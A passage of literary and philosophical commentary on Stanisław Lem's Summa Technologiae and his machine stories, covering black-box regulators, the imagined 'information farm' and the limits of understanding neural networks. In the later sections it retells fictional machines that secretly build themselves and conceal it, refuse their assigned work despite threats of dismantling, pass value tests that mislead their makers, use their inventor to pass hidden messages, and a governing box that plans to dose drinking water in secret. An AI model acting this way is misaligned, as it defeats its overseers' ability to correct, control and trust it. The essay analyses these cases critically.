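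Gödel found better support in Turing's work on universal machines, which can imitate any other computing machine given the right instructions. Turing had proved that no machine can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop. A complete account of what a universal machine does would therefore have to cover its programs one by one without end, although the machine is finite and may be simple. Von Neumann's conjecture would be that very complicated finite machines come some way towards this extreme. It is still only a conjecture about any particular machine. Turing ruled out a single method of prediction that works for all programs, but programmers routinely predict what particular programs will do.

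Lem comes close to von Neumann's idea in the next chapter of *Summa*. He says a written account of the nerve impulses in one sneeze would fill a volume whose cover had to be lifted with a crane, so the best representation of such a process is the process itself. But he also sees that the length of a description depends on what people want to know. Two numbers, the angle and the speed, are enough to predict how a hanged man will swing, but predicting what a living man will do next takes an enormous number of them. Von Neumann was talking about complete descriptions, and for many purposes an incomplete one will do. Despite his suggestion, von Neumann still believed that people needed a new, essentially logical theory to understand very complicated automata.

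If von Neumann was right about some machine, its simplest description would be its wiring diagram, and somebody could still know its workings in the sense of having a copy of that diagram. People who train neural networks are in this position. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its programmers can read all of its millions of connection strengths but still can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

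They argue that a compact description is missing. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. They knew of nothing comparable for the board game Go, where a short list of rules leaves out most of the skill. They expect the same of any system that deals with the everyday world, because so much of what people know about it doesn't follow from any rule. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them.

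The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed that understanding in general is a kind of compression. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that, on his account, people understand a thing better if they can produce more information about it from less memorised information. On this view, someone who had memorised a network's connection strengths and could only recite them would hardly understand the network.

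There is some reason to expect that shorter descriptions exist. A network that only memorised its training examples would be useless on new ones, so *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network which does well on new examples must have learned some of the structure in its data, and that structure can be compressed. This seems right, but the compressed version may still be far too long for anyone to follow. Lillicrap and Kording report that other researchers had compressed networks for classifying photographs to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people found the smaller networks no easier to understand.

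So "no one can know it" is too strong. Lem could have said that some machines may have no description of their workings that is both accurate and short enough for a person to use. People have to study a given machine to find out whether that is true of it.

### Three questions of understanding

When Lem says that nobody will know how a machine works, he runs together three questions of understanding:

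- How did the search arrive at this system?
- How does the system work?
- Why is its result right?

People can often answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others. The programmers of a neural network know how the search arrived at it, because they wrote the training procedure, but they may not know how the trained network works. An anatomist may know how an eye works but little about how it evolved. A schoolchild can carry out every step of long division without knowing why the answer is right. The teacher of the children who learned to solve simultaneous equations could explain how they had learned and why their answers were right, but probably not what went on in their heads.

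In Lem's ditch argument, the jumper can ignore both how the system works and why his jump succeeded, because he can see which side of the ditch he is on. Lem then turns to machines whose results are harder to judge.

### A box that cannot report harm

One of these is Beer's regulator for a steel mill. Beer had modelled it on a living organism, which does whatever it must to survive. Some experts objected that it lacked "religion" and asked whether it might destroy the mill's competitors if it could. Beer answered that the owners would sit above the regulator and take the general decisions. Lem doesn't think this solves the problem, because the regulator will still be making moral decisions whenever the mill runs best with fewer workers or lower pay. If it has to refer every such decision to the owners, it no longer regulates anything. If it doesn't, it may do its job so well that it bankrupts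 the competition and damages the whole economy. Programmers could build labour law into its rules, but it might then treat the workers better and rival firms worse.

The owners can't rely on the regulator to warn them. It cannot detect when it is doing harm or to whom, and Lem says nobody can expect it to report on its inner states, since nobody knows what they are.

Lem then imagines a larger black box that governs the economy and keeps the standard of living stable. It calculates that the population is growing too fast. It has information about a harmless chemical that reduces the number of days on which women can conceive, and it plans to add this secretly to the drinking water, because people who knew would drink from wells. Lem supposes that the designers foresaw this sort of thing, so they programmed the box to publish all its plans and gave a board of human advisers the power to stop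 it, which the board does.

Some time later the box detects that births fall as more people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, and it begins promoting the medicine. The medicine causes a genetic mutation that is harmless on its own but reduces fertility when combined with a second mutation, caused by a popular baldness remedy. The box reports the correlation to the board, as its program requires. The board tests the medicine on animals and finds no effect on fertility, because the animals haven't taken the baldness remedy.

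Lem insists that this involves no deception. The box outputs all the information it has, and it has none about genes. Like the girl in Ashby's example who leaned on the hot stove, it can't react to damage that it doesn't register. Lem adds that people might discover a century later that their prosperity had left every sixth child with a short tail.

Opening the box would have done the board little good. The advisers already knew the relevant fact about how it worked, that it had found a link between the medicine and falling births, and nobody knew why the link existed. Lem concludes that people should use black boxes to study societies but keep the decisions for themselves. In his story, however, the decision was the advisers' to make, and they let the medicine through.

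## How the information farm was supposed to work

In Lem's story about the medicine, the box found that births fell as more people took it, but nobody had a theory that connected the two. Lem wanted the information farm to supply theories. He describes it in a later chapter of *Summa*, "The Creation of Worlds", where he spends many pages on what science is before he gets to the machinery, and apologises to the reader for the delay. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing*, a review of the English translation, sums up the farm as a controlled evolution in which the genes of microorganisms model theories. But Lem proposed synthetic molecules, not microbes, and he wanted each one to grow like an embryo as well as compete like an animal. (The review also mentions that Zylinska translated the fourth edition, of 1974, so some of the details may be later than 1964.)

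### What the farm has to produce

For Lem, a theory is a structure that people can transform by fixed rules, so that its successive states match the successive states of something in the world. It needs an input, the facts it generalises, and an output, the facts it predicts, without which nobody can test it. A theory applies to a class of things, such as all the balls on a billiard table or all the positions of one ball, and the larger the class, the better the theory.

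A theory can cover a large class only by leaving things out. A model of Mr Smith's brain might include the facts that he is bad at maths and that he met his aunt yesterday, but the more such facts it includes, the less well it describes anyone else's. Lem imagines a Martian who wants to know what people look like. A blurry photograph would help him more than a sharp portrait of Mr Smith, which might lead him to think all humans have a bulbous nose and a bruise under the left eye. A machine that copied everything in full detail would be a "universal plagiarizer" and would never produce a theory. The farm therefore has to identify which variables it can drop.

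One way to find a theory is to go through every possible one. Lem says that cyberneticists were trying to build machines that form hypotheses and let the hypotheses compete. He says that with five variables, a machine that does a million operations a second can go through "all of their values" in two hours, but with six, the job takes thirty thousand such machines several dozen years. He doesn't give the calculation, and the jump is far too large for yes-or-no variables, because a sixth would only double the number of combinations, from 32 to 64.

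The figures make sense if the machine goes through rules instead of combinations. This is a reconstruction, since Lem doesn't say what he counted. Suppose each variable is either yes or no, and a rule specifies whether some event will happen for each combination of variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, each with two possible answers, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. Two variables have four combinations and sixteen rules. Five have 32 combinations and 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion, which a machine checking a million a second would get through in 72 minutes. Six have 2⁶⁴ rules, which would take thirty thousand machines about twenty years. Both of Lem's figures fit if checking a rule takes about 1.7 operations instead of one, which raises the 72 minutes to his two hours and the twenty years to a little over thirty.

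Lem concludes that no system could deal with more than several dozen unconnected variables, even if it were as large as the Metagalaxy, an old word for the observable universe. If he was counting rules, this limit is far too high, because a machine that size could check every rule for eight variables but not for nine. Nine variables have 2⁵¹² rules, or about 10¹⁵⁴. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and if each had checked a trillion rules a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 10¹⁰⁹ by now.

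Organisms cope with many more variables than that because they don't control them all. Lem points out that no organism consists of only a few million atoms, and he thinks this is because random motion at that scale leaves too many independent variables to regulate. Living things consist of cells that regulate most of their own processes, so the main regulator controls very little of what happens below it. Ashby had similarly proposed keeping most of a large system's variables constant most of the time. Lem expects the farm to need levels of regulation too.

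### An egg as a calculation

Lem next looks in nature for something that handles many variables well, starting with the brain. A skier on a slalom course controls hundreds or perhaps thousands of variables at once, nearly all of them without thinking. A mathematician controls very few, but can follow a far longer chain of steps. Lem thinks people need these long chains because they can't take in a complicated process all at once, and he doesn't consider the chains something to be proud of. He compares formal mathematics to a fence that a blind person holds on to while walking.

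Lem thought scientists couldn't overcome the limits of a single mind by working together. Einstein built on the work of Galileo, Newton and Lorentz, but he still had to grasp the whole of relativity himself, which was possible because it has few variables. A theory that needed thousands of variables might be too complex for anyone to grasp.

So Lem chooses the fertilised egg as his model instead. Suppose someone wrote down every reaction in a developing embryo in the notation chemists use for hydrogen burning to make water. Lem estimates that a grown organism contains about 10²⁵ bits of information at the molecular level, so the account would run to quadrillions of formulas and would not fit on all the land and oceans of the Earth. But someone who just wants the organism can fertilise an egg and wait, and it will turn itself into "the required solution". Lem says the same of stars and planets,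 which move under their mutual attraction even though astronomers have no general formula for the motion of many such bodies.

A natural process, however, only solves the problem of its own outcome. An egg develops into one particular organism, and the planets' motion gives only their own positions. Someone who wanted to learn where Jupiter will be in a century by watching it would have to wait a century. To be useful as a calculation, a natural process has to stand in for a different process, and to provide a forecast, it also has to run faster than that process. Lem discusses the first requirement at length but hardly touches on the second.

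Lem also likes the genotype because it stores information densely and robustly. A sperm cell holds far more information per unit of volume than a brain does. He compares the genotype to print, in which letters form words and words form sentences. A reader can often make out a damaged page because the text contains redundant information. Similarly, a damaged egg can sometimes still develop into a healthy organism.

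Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, quotes a later passage of *Summa* in which Lem prefers a "chromosomal" model, which produces things without intelligence, to a "brain" model. Brown takes this preference as evidence that Lem anticipated deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The preference does show that Lem trusted growth and selection more than design, but he chose the chromosomal model for the farm to get theories without building an intelligence. Brown has better evidence in another passage, where Lem discusses perceptrons, early neural networks that learned to recognise simple figures, and suggests that later ones might help people understand intuition.

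### The game with capes

Lem explains selection through a children's game. The players divide into equal groups, each representing one generation. Every child in the first group gets a packet containing a foil cape and a set of instructions, which together represent a fertilised egg. The child puts on the cape and runs down a hallway with dark grey walls, while a marksman stands outside an open window with a toy gun that fires peas. A child who is hit counts as dead, and one who gets through puts the cape and instructions back in the packet and hands it to someone in the next group.

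The capes range from very light grey to nearly black. The marksman most easily hits children who stand out against the walls, so after some rounds most of the remaining capes are dark grey. The children also learn to run fast and keep low, which helps them, but they can't put these skills in the packet, so the next group has to learn them again. Lem uses this difference to distinguish what organisms inherit from what they acquire during their lives.

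New kinds of cape come from errors. The factory makes a few spotted ones by mistake, and the marksman soon gets rid of them. But the same error becomes useful if someone covers the walls with spotted paper, because the children in spotted capes then survive and the others don't.

Lem's game needs somebody to copy the winning packets, but he never mentions copying. Each survivor hands on a single packet, so the number of capes falls in every round. If the marksman hits half the runners each time, thirty-two capes shrink to one after five rounds. In nature, survivors have more than one offspring, which replaces the dead and spreads the useful traits. Lem's description of the farm leaves out copying too.

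Lem also uses errors to distinguish two kinds of information. Selective information measures how improbable a message is, and structural information is what a reader can learn about the world from it. In the English version of his example, a fly leaves a smudge on the sentence "boron is a chemical element", so that the first word reads "moron". Picking out the first word takes 6.6 binary digits (log₂100) if the reader knows it must be one of about a hundred elements, and 15.6 if it could be any of 50,000 words. The smudge increases the selective information, because the new sentence is less probable, but reduces the structural information, because it is false.

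An engineer who runs a telegraph line cares only about selective information. A sentence of a hundred letters takes the same effort to send whether it comes from a newspaper or from Einstein. Lem wants to farm structural information, which depends on a match with the world. A spotted cape is rare in either hallway, but it matches only the hallway with spotted wallpaper.

Selection in nature doesn't quite produce this kind of information. A thick shell helps a tortoise survive, but nobody could study the shell and predict what the tortoise's enemies will do next. Lem therefore replaces survival of the best adapted with a new rule for the farm: "that which expresses the environment most adequately survives".

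He illustrates the difference with a riverbed full of gravel. If someone puts a series of barriers with round holes across the river, only round stones get to the end. This selection makes order out of disorder, but the stones represent only themselves. The barriers test a property of the stones alone. To produce knowledge, a selector has to compare each candidate with something outside the farm.

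### Carriers and sieves

The farm starts with ordinary science, in which people pick a phenomenon, collect facts about it and decide which variables seem important. Chemists then make carriers, which are molecules whose chemical development should parallel the phenomenon. Lem suggests large synthetic polymers that grow by attaching particles of "food" from the liquid around them. He stresses that a carrier has to develop. A model of a fertilised egg made of little balls contains the same information as the egg, but it never turns into an animal.

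The operators put several trillion carriers into the first container. They choose carriers known to start off in the right direction, but these differ in how they continue. The container is a sieve whose instruments record the state of the real phenomenon. It then produces a mass of tiny specks whose molecular shape encodes that state. The specks collide with the carriers. If a carrier has reached the same state as the phenomenon, it fits a speck, and the two stick together and drop out of the liquid. Lem compares this to a blood test in which antibodies clump together with matching antigens.

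The carriers that drop out move on to a second container, where another sieve compares them with a later state of the phenomenon. The rest go to waste. This repeats through a series of containers, so the carriers left at the end have matched the phenomenon at every stage. The chemists know what these carriers were made of at the start, so they know which molecules model the phenomenon and can presumably make more of them.

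Lem doesn't say how many sieves this would take, but a rough calculation shows how strong the method is. Suppose the farm starts with a trillion carriers, all of them wrong, and a wrong carrier passes any given sieve by luck one time in ten. A hundred billion get through the first sieve, ten billion through the second, and after twelve sieves one is left on average. The probability that at least one survives is about 63 per cent after twelve sieves and about one in a thousand after fifteen. So a few more sieves can make up for an enormous number of wrong carriers, provided passing one sieve by luck doesn't make a carrier more likely to pass the next.

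This assumption fails for carriers that are wrong in a consistent way. When a pendulum swings gently, its period depends almost entirely on its length. A carrier that embodied the rule that only length matters would pass every sieve connected to a gently swinging pendulum, even a thousand of them. But a pendulum that swings out to 90 degrees on each side takes about 18 per cent longer over each swing, and the carrier would get this wrong. Passing many sieves shows only that a carrier works under the conditions in which it was tested. The operators would need to connect sieves to many kinds of pendulum and think to include one with a wide swing.

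The larger problem is that the carriers don't breed. Lem says earlier that pieces of information should fertilise one another, cross-breed and mutate, but when he describes the carriers and sieves, the survivors only move on to the next container. Like the children in the hallway, they never make copies, so the farm can find only what was in the first container. Three trillion carriers, each with a random yes-or-no rule for five variables, would include every possible rule about 700 times over, but with six variables, the chance that they would include the right rule is about one in six million.

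Lem partly avoids this difficulty by starting with carriers that people already know to be promising, but then people have done much of the searching. It would be better to let the survivors of each sieve make imperfect copies of themselves, as Lem seems to have intended, so that the farm could try carriers that nobody had put in. Ashby's arithmetic suggests that this could be very fast if partial success counts. It would count to some extent, because a carrier that was right for five stages would leave more copies than one that failed at the first. But a sieve that accepts only an exact fit would discard nearly right carriers along with the hopeless ones.

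One improvement Lem himself suggests is to let carriers pass on to their offspring what they acquire during their development. The designers of a farm can choose how heredity works in it, so they could allow this kind of inheritance, which the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly attributed to animals.

### From single cases to a theory

A theory of pendulums has to cover more than the one pendulum that a carrier matches, so Lem imagines a separate population of carriers for each phenomenon in a class, which he supposes has seven hundred million members. The instruments would be a much bigger obstacle than the material, because somebody would have to connect sieves to seven hundred million different things. Three trillion carriers for each phenomenon come to about 2 × 10²¹ molecules, which would weigh about three and a half kilograms in total if each molecule weighed a million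 times as much as a hydrogen atom.

The farm then produces a second generation of carriers, which model the first generation instead of the original phenomena. Different carriers in the second generation leave out different variables. If a carrier leaves out an important variable, its development drifts away from that of the first generation and a sieve removes it, while carriers that leave out only unimportant variables pass through. People chose the variables for the first generation, but from here on the selection is automatic.

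Suppose the class consists of falling stones. Each carrier in the first generation matches one particular stone, including its colour and the height it falls from. In the second generation, a carrier that leaves out the height fails because it can't predict when the stone will land, but one that leaves out the colour predicts the landing just as well as before. When all the survivors have practically the same structure, Lem says a theory of the class has "crystallized". If they still differ, the selection goes on.

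But the sieves that Lem describes wouldn't remove a carrier for keeping the colour, as long as the colour made no difference to its predictions. They remove carriers that leave out too much, but give no advantage to those that leave out irrelevant details. The farm would need some extra pressure towards simplicity. If food were scarce, for example, smaller carriers might finish developing sooner and leave more copies.

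Lem's test for a finished theory is not reliable either. All the survivors might share the same mistake, as they would if they had all come from gently swinging pendulums. Two carriers with different structures might also embody the same theory, just as two formulas can look different and always give the same number. And since the second generation has to match the first, it will inherit any mistake shared by the first. At some point the higher generations have to be tested against the real phenomena.

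The process then repeats. Theories of several classes compete to represent a class of classes, then a still wider one. Lem calls this biological evolution turned upside down, because life began with a single kind of cell and branched into millions of species, whereas the farm begins with millions of separate cases and joins them together. A theory of everything that exists, which Lem calls a "jewel of cognition", would be at the top. He considers it unattainable and mentions it only for completeness.

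### How the farm differs from Ashby's amplifier

Both the farm and the intelligence amplifier choose among many candidates, and Lem brings up Ashby to show that there is more than one way to do this. He retells Ashby's point that a cubic centimetre of air spells out any formula by chance, and adds that the air in his room must also contain much clearer statements about information farming than the ones he has written. (He says that such a formula needs only a dozen or so binary symbols, which must be a slip, because twelve of them can distinguish only 4,096 messages.)

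Ashby wanted to start with the greatest possible variety and filter it. Lem wanted to start with a moderate variety of things that already have some order, as a fertilised egg does, and let them develop. In the amplifier, the selector does nearly all the work, while in the farm the candidates do some of it by growing. The farm should waste less, but it can also miss more, because the right formula is certain to turn up in the air sooner or later but may not be among the carriers that the chemists thought promising.

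The tests also differ. The user of Ashby's amplifier wants a way to reach a goal and sets the conditions for a solution. The operators of a farm want an account of how a phenomenon behaves, so they point the farm's sieves at it, and the carriers have to match whatever the phenomenon does.

Lem thinks something like Ashby's amplifier already exists. Mathematicians keep producing formal systems, most of which describe nothing in particular, and scientists search through them for the ones that fit. The English mathematician Arthur Cayley invented the algebra of matrices decades before the physicist Werner Heisenberg found a use for it in quantum mechanics. Mathematicians are a much better source than a cubic centimetre of air, because they supply many kinds of order instead of noise.

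Lem claims that mathematics would be "extremely easy" to farm. The starting molecule would encode a set of axioms and the rules for transforming them, and would grow into a crystal that embodied the consequences. An engineer could put in the requirements for a machine, wait for the growth to stop at the required values, and translate the crystal back into a design. This farm would need no sieves connected to the world, because the result follows from the axioms. Lem doesn't explain what chemistry would make this easy.

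A farm that studies the world would still leave a good deal of work for people. They would have to decide what is worth treating as a system, which is simple for a star but much harder for a cloud. They would also collect the first facts, choose the first variables, and set up the instruments. Lem could imagine a farm that did all this from nothing, but he thought it might take as long as biological evolution did. Even with human help, he expected no striking discoveries until the farm had been running for some time.

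People would also have to keep supervising the farm, which would otherwise make the flood of information worse. In a long note, Lem admits that a farm can't tell which discoveries matter. It might discover how to travel between galaxies, or that someone could dye Jupiter's clouds golden, and it would treat the two discoveries alike. It could show what was possible but not whether anyone ought to do it. He compares a farm that gets too far ahead to one that opens in the early Middle Ages and delivers atomic technology and radio astronomy to people who can't use them.

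This admission weakens Lem's case for the farm more than he allows. He wanted it because there would be too few scientists to study everything, but the farm would itself need scientists to judge which of its subjects were worth pursuing. It would save labour only if choosing subjects and reading finished theories took much less time than finding the theories. That may well be true for a single theory, but with millions of them, somebody would need another way to sort the results. In his note, Lem ends up asking for a machine librarian that would have to understand science better than all the researchers put together.

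### Reading the finished theory

Lem writes that every theory carried by the specks is a source of information that people can code into a language they understand. The farm would therefore give its owners a written law, whereas the owners of his black box get only its results and never learn the rule behind them. The farm's owners still wouldn't know how it had reached the law, because nobody would follow trillions of carriers to see where each one failed. But they could test the law in new conditions, for instance by giving the pendulum a harder push.

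They might still not know why the law was true, but Lem didn't think ordinary science did much better. In his view, to explain something is to show that it resembles something familiar, and much of modern physics doesn't resemble anything familiar. He compares its abstract terms to the rungs of a ladder to an attic. The attic may hold something valuable, such as a new source of energy, but it makes no sense to ask what the ladder means.

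He supports this with a game between two mathematicians, who play Nature and the Scientist. Nature sits in a separate room and now and then holds up a pair of numbers at the window. She makes each pair from the last by picking one of fifty operations at random, and one of these depends on whether her left ear itches. The first number must always be smaller than the second, and at least one of them must contain a zero next to an odd digit. The Scientist sees only the numbers. After a while he works out both rules, and later he notices that Nature prefers some operations to others, but he will never find a formula for when her ear itches. He may also decide that Nature likes zeros, when really somebody has told her to use them.

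Like the Scientist, the sieves can only compare predictions with what happens, so a winning carrier may work in a completely different way from the phenomenon it matches. Translating the carrier would produce a useful predictive law, but the law's parts might not correspond to anything on the other side of the wall.

Lem isn't consistent about how much people would be able to read. In the note on the farm's dangers, he warns that a farm which lost touch with its civilisation would produce information that nobody could translate. In the section after "Information Farming", he predicts that science will one day produce predictions without explanations, because the things people want to control will have too many variables for them to understand. His own example of a finished theory fits this better than it fits a readable law. He says that carriers could model five bodies attracting one another,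 and that people would set the carriers developing and get the positions of the real bodies. That is a forecast, and people could use it without anybody having stated a rule. (Astronomers can also calculate such positions step by step, without a general formula, to whatever accuracy they need over a limited time.)

Majewski thinks Lem wanted the farm to do away with theory, and objects that it doesn't. Chemical reactions replace the scientist's reasoning, but they produce lumps of matter from which somebody still has to decipher a theory, so Lem only appears to turn theory into practice. Majewski calls the result "only a building instruction", not a building. He suspects that Lem either missed this contradiction or deliberately ignored it.

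The objection is right about what the farm produces, but it does little to weaken the case for the farm as a remedy for a shortage of scientists. Lem said he wanted to automate science, and science produces theories. He also describes a separate kind of carrier that would build things instead of studying them. This "working sperm" would contain a plan and the means to carry it out. Someone could plant it in sand on another planet, where it would make anything that can be made from silica.

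Majewski is less convincing when he says that once theories are molecules, we no longer have to ask whether a sign matches its object. The sieve still has to translate the state of a pendulum into the shape of a speck, and people still have to translate the winning carrier back into words. A bad code at either end would ruin the result, just as a bad notation would on paper.

Majewski looks for modern counterparts in quantum computers, machines that combine hardware with living matter, and the storage of text in DNA. He doubts that quantum computers could add new knowledge to their databases on their own. DNA storage seems close to Lem's idea because it puts language into molecules, but it lacks the growth that Lem cared about most. A book stored in DNA doesn't grow into anything, just as the model egg made of little balls doesn't.

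Lem admits that nobody knew how to build a carrier or even where to look for the material, and he calls his scheme "very primitive". He compares himself to Liao Shi Ming, who taught a student to fight dragons, only for the student to find that there were none. Without a suitable molecule, the farm was a list of requirements, and nobody could tell whether any real substance would meet them.

Lem may have been looking for the wrong kind of material. He remarks that nobody would need the farm if the signs in written equations could act on one another, which they can't. That is true on paper, but a computer program can hold a formula, work out what it predicts, compare the prediction with a measurement, and then discard the formula or copy it with small changes. Lem had already said, when he introduced the game with capes, that a digital machine could imitate selection. Programmers later bred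 equations in this way without using polymers.

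## Lem's stories and later essays about machines nobody understands

In *Summa*, the engineer who builds a black box wants results and doesn't mind not knowing how it works. Lem also wrote stories about inventors who are willing to work this way, and few of them stay content. Some build machines that do things they never asked for. In "Non Serviam", Dobb gets exactly the machine he wanted and can't bring himself to switch it off.

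### Diagoras and his go-betweens

Lem published "Doctor Diagoras" in 1964, the same year as *Summa*. The BookBrainz entry *Doktor Diagoras* lists it as part of the series about Ijon Tichy, a space traveller who meets many inventors. Diagoras wants a device that can think spontaneously and improve itself, so he makes a succession of them, each more independent than the last. He experiments on two of them and eventually realises that they have been using him to carry messages to each other. He knows how he started them, but he doesn't understand what they have become or what they have been saying.

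This is a difficulty for anyone who studies a black box from outside. The usual method assumes that the experimenter chooses the inputs. If the box can influence what he tries next, his notes describe a loop that includes him. Jarzebski (1986), in *Stanislaw Lem's STAR DIARIES*, identifies the presumptuousness of the intellect as the common theme of the Tichy stories. Diagoras is presumptuous in this way, and as a result he becomes part of his own apparatus.

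### Bacteria that write

Lem came closest to writing a story about the information farm in *Imaginary Magnitude* (1973), a collection of introductions to books that don't exist. In "Eruntics", Reginald Gulliver, an amateur bacteriologist, decides to teach bacteria to write English in Morse code. He can't instruct them because they have no senses or nerves, so he makes writing a condition of survival. A sensor watches each colony grow on a dish of jelly, and a laser kills any bacteria that spread outside a narrow line. Gulliver repeats this 45,000 times, using two thousand dishes at once, until two of the dishes contain a mutant strain that can grow only in dashes.

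Gulliver breeds from that strain. After four million more experiments, his bacteria respond to mortal danger by forming three dots, Morse code for S, because a computer removes the danger when they do. After eleven years, a strain writes "good morning" when he turns on the light. He never supposes that the bacteria understand any of this.

Gulliver's method is better than the one in *Summa*. Unlike the carriers in the farm, bacteria copy themselves, and their copying errors can give Gulliver strains that were in none of his dishes at the start. He also works in stages, from dashes to letters to sentences. Killing every colony that failed to write a sentence would have left him with no bacteria on the first day.

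But Gulliver ends up with bacteria that predict the future, which he didn't breed them to do. While he is trying to produce bacterial poetry, a strain sends distress signals although nothing is wrong with its jelly. Twenty-nine hours later, plaster falls from the ceiling and crushes the dishes. Later strains predict an electricity-meter reading six months ahead, the number of kittens the neighbour's cat will have, and the introductions to books that nobody will publish until the next century. Gulliver knows how he selected the strains but has only guesses about how they predict. He can't ask them, because they can write but not read. Sometimes they produce strings of numbers that may be perfectly good predictions, but it is very hard to tell what the numbers refer to.

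Gulliver separates predictions from babble by keeping at least sixty strains in separate dishes and believing them only when they agree. This is much the same as Lem's test for a finished theory in *Summa*, and it has the same weakness, since related strains may share a mistake. Gulliver expects good style from cholera bacteria because they are shaped like commas, and he dies while teaching them, before he can find out whether his strains share mistakes.

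### Persons in a computer

"Non Serviam" appeared in *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), which consists mainly of reviews of non-existent books. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Lem, Stanisław* sees some of Lem's pieces of this kind as developments of ideas from *Summa*. The book under review is by a Professor James Dobb, who grows reasoning beings called personoids inside a computer. Their surroundings are purely mathematical, and they can't perceive the machine or the room it stands in. Dobb sets up their world and then leaves them to develop. They argue about whether anybody made them, and one of them concludes that even if there is a creator, they owe him nothing. (The title is Latin for "I will not serve".)

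Dobb understands his creations better than Lem's other inventors understand theirs. He can follow their debates, and he knows the answer to the question they are arguing about. But he doesn't know what he owes them. His university pays for the electricity and will some day want to end the experiment, which would end their world. He intends to put this off for as long as he can.

*Summa* explains why breeding can put someone in this position. Bogna Konior's *Existential Technologies* (2025) quotes a passage in which Lem says that evolution works ruthlessly but bears no responsibility, since nobody is in charge of it. A person who learns its methods, however, can't pretend to be merely gathering information. This matters a great deal for Dobb, because anything he discards is a person, and hardly at all for the information farm, which discards molecules.

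### Golem XIV

Lem's fullest account of a machine that surpasses its makers is *Golem XIV*, which he began to publish in 1973 and extended in 1981. In the book, the United States wants a computer that can take over its military strategy. Engineers build every generation of computers themselves until about 2000. Then they start using a national computer network as an artificial environment, where new designs develop from earlier ones at night, when the network is mostly idle. Sixty-five generations follow in barely a decade, and the engineers build only the most promising designs.

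Lem doesn't say how the network chooses among the designs. This is a large omission, because the test determines what a breeder gets, as Gulliver's laser did. One of the builders does make the argument from *Summa* that a lesser mind can't assemble a greater one. So the builders had to make an embryo that would keep developing by itself.

The same builder adds that the embryo must exceed a certain size, and he compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement a machine makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9 further improvements. Then one improvement leads to about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process dies out. If the figure is 1.1, each round tends to bring more improvements than the one before. The builder says only that theory predicted this, and intelligence may not really grow this way.

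To make the machines obey, the builders put obedience to the President and the national interest into their structure, rather than teaching them ethics as one teaches people. This obedience is meant to work like a bodily urge, which a person can't abolish by deciding to. Professor Eldon Patch warns that a sufficiently advanced computer may question every principle built into it and get around the ones it can't openly oppose. Officials ridicule him. In 2019 a computer called Ethor Bis passes every test designed to subvert its values, and public anxiety dies down.

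Four years later, Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence. Its successor, Golem XIV, announces that it has no interest in American military supremacy, and doesn't change its mind when officials threaten to dismantle it. An even more powerful machine, Honest Annie, completes nine months of education and then stops answering. The government has spent $276 billion on the machines, which one professor describes as a set of philosophers.

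The builder in *Summa* gives up understanding in exchange for results. The builders of Golem XIV also give up understanding, but they get a machine that is far more intelligent than they are and won't do the job. They had relied on tests, and the reassuring results came from earlier machines such as Ethor Bis. Its good behaviour was evidence about its successors only if they resembled it, and the purpose of the programme was to produce machines that were different.

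Golem gradually went from being built by people to building itself, and it told nobody. When a congressional committee asks why, it answers that Daedalus also declined to tell King Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax. Looking inside Golem might have helped, though it would not have helped with the box in *Summa* that promoted a medicine against tooth decay.

Golem has no interest in power, so it doesn't try to seize it. This fits *Summa*, where Lem dismisses the idea of a machine revolt, but Golem's builders did nothing to bring about this indifference. They had tried to give Golem a set of motives and failed, and they were lucky that the motives it ended up with were harmless.

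Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then spend years talking to Golem. It can model a visitor's mind well enough to predict what he will say, but the scientists can't work out which visitors it will agree to see. One of them, Irving Creve, admits that they understand it no better than on the day it came into existence. "One cannot say that we created it," he writes, because the laws of nature created it and people merely detected those laws. That view would relieve its makers of most of their responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with what Lem says about responsibility in *Summa*.

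Lem considers using machines to explain other machines in "A History of Bitic Literature", also in *Imaginary Magnitude*, which describes a future discipline that studies books written by computers. Scholars can explain some of these books. One computer, while translating Dostoevsky, writes a new novel in Russian that an expert takes for his. It had mapped his works in a space of meanings, where they formed a ring with a gap, and it wrote the novel to fill the gap. But human readers can't understand the computers' later books. Scholars can use machines to interpret them, but the amount of machinery needed grows exponentially with the difficulty of the text, so the method eventually fails.

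The scholars advise people not to despair that they can't fully understand something they have made, since astronomers accept that they will never know everything about the universe. The comparison is comforting as long as the machines only write books. But people may also have to decide whether to put machines in charge of nuclear weapons, and astronomers face no such decision about the universe.

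### Weapons without minds

In "The Upside-Down Evolution", from *One Human Minute* (1986), Lem drops the assumption that a better machine has to be more intelligent. Weapons have become so expensive that even rich countries can afford very few. Designers notice that most of what a soldier does takes instinct and not much thought, and they turn for a model to insects. They replace armies with swarms of tiny artificial insects, which are cheap and can go on fighting after losing a large part of their number. Natural evolution began with small, simple creatures and reached intelligence late, whereas the weapons shrink and lose their intelligence, which explains the title. (Lem had described the information farm in the same words, but for a different reason.)

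These weapons won't refuse orders on philosophical grounds, and their designers may know how each insect works, but they no longer know who is attacking whom. An epidemic or a failed harvest may be a natural disaster or the work of an enemy's swarm, so governments can't tell whether they are at war. Lem had imagined a swarm with no makers left in *The Invincible* (1964). The MIT Press Reader's *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* describes how a spaceship's crew in that novel finds a form of life that has apparently evolved from self-copying machines.

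Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, argues that Lem's other works put the optimism of *Summa* in brackets, and sometimes in quotation marks. This is true of its optimism about living with such machines, but the stories are, if anything, more optimistic than *Summa* about making them. Gulliver succeeds with his bacteria in eleven years and the Pentagon has its philosophers in a few decades, far sooner than Lem thought likely in *Summa*. The stories are no evidence that breeding would work, because a writer has to assume the machine exists in order to describe what it does to people.

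### Lem's second thoughts

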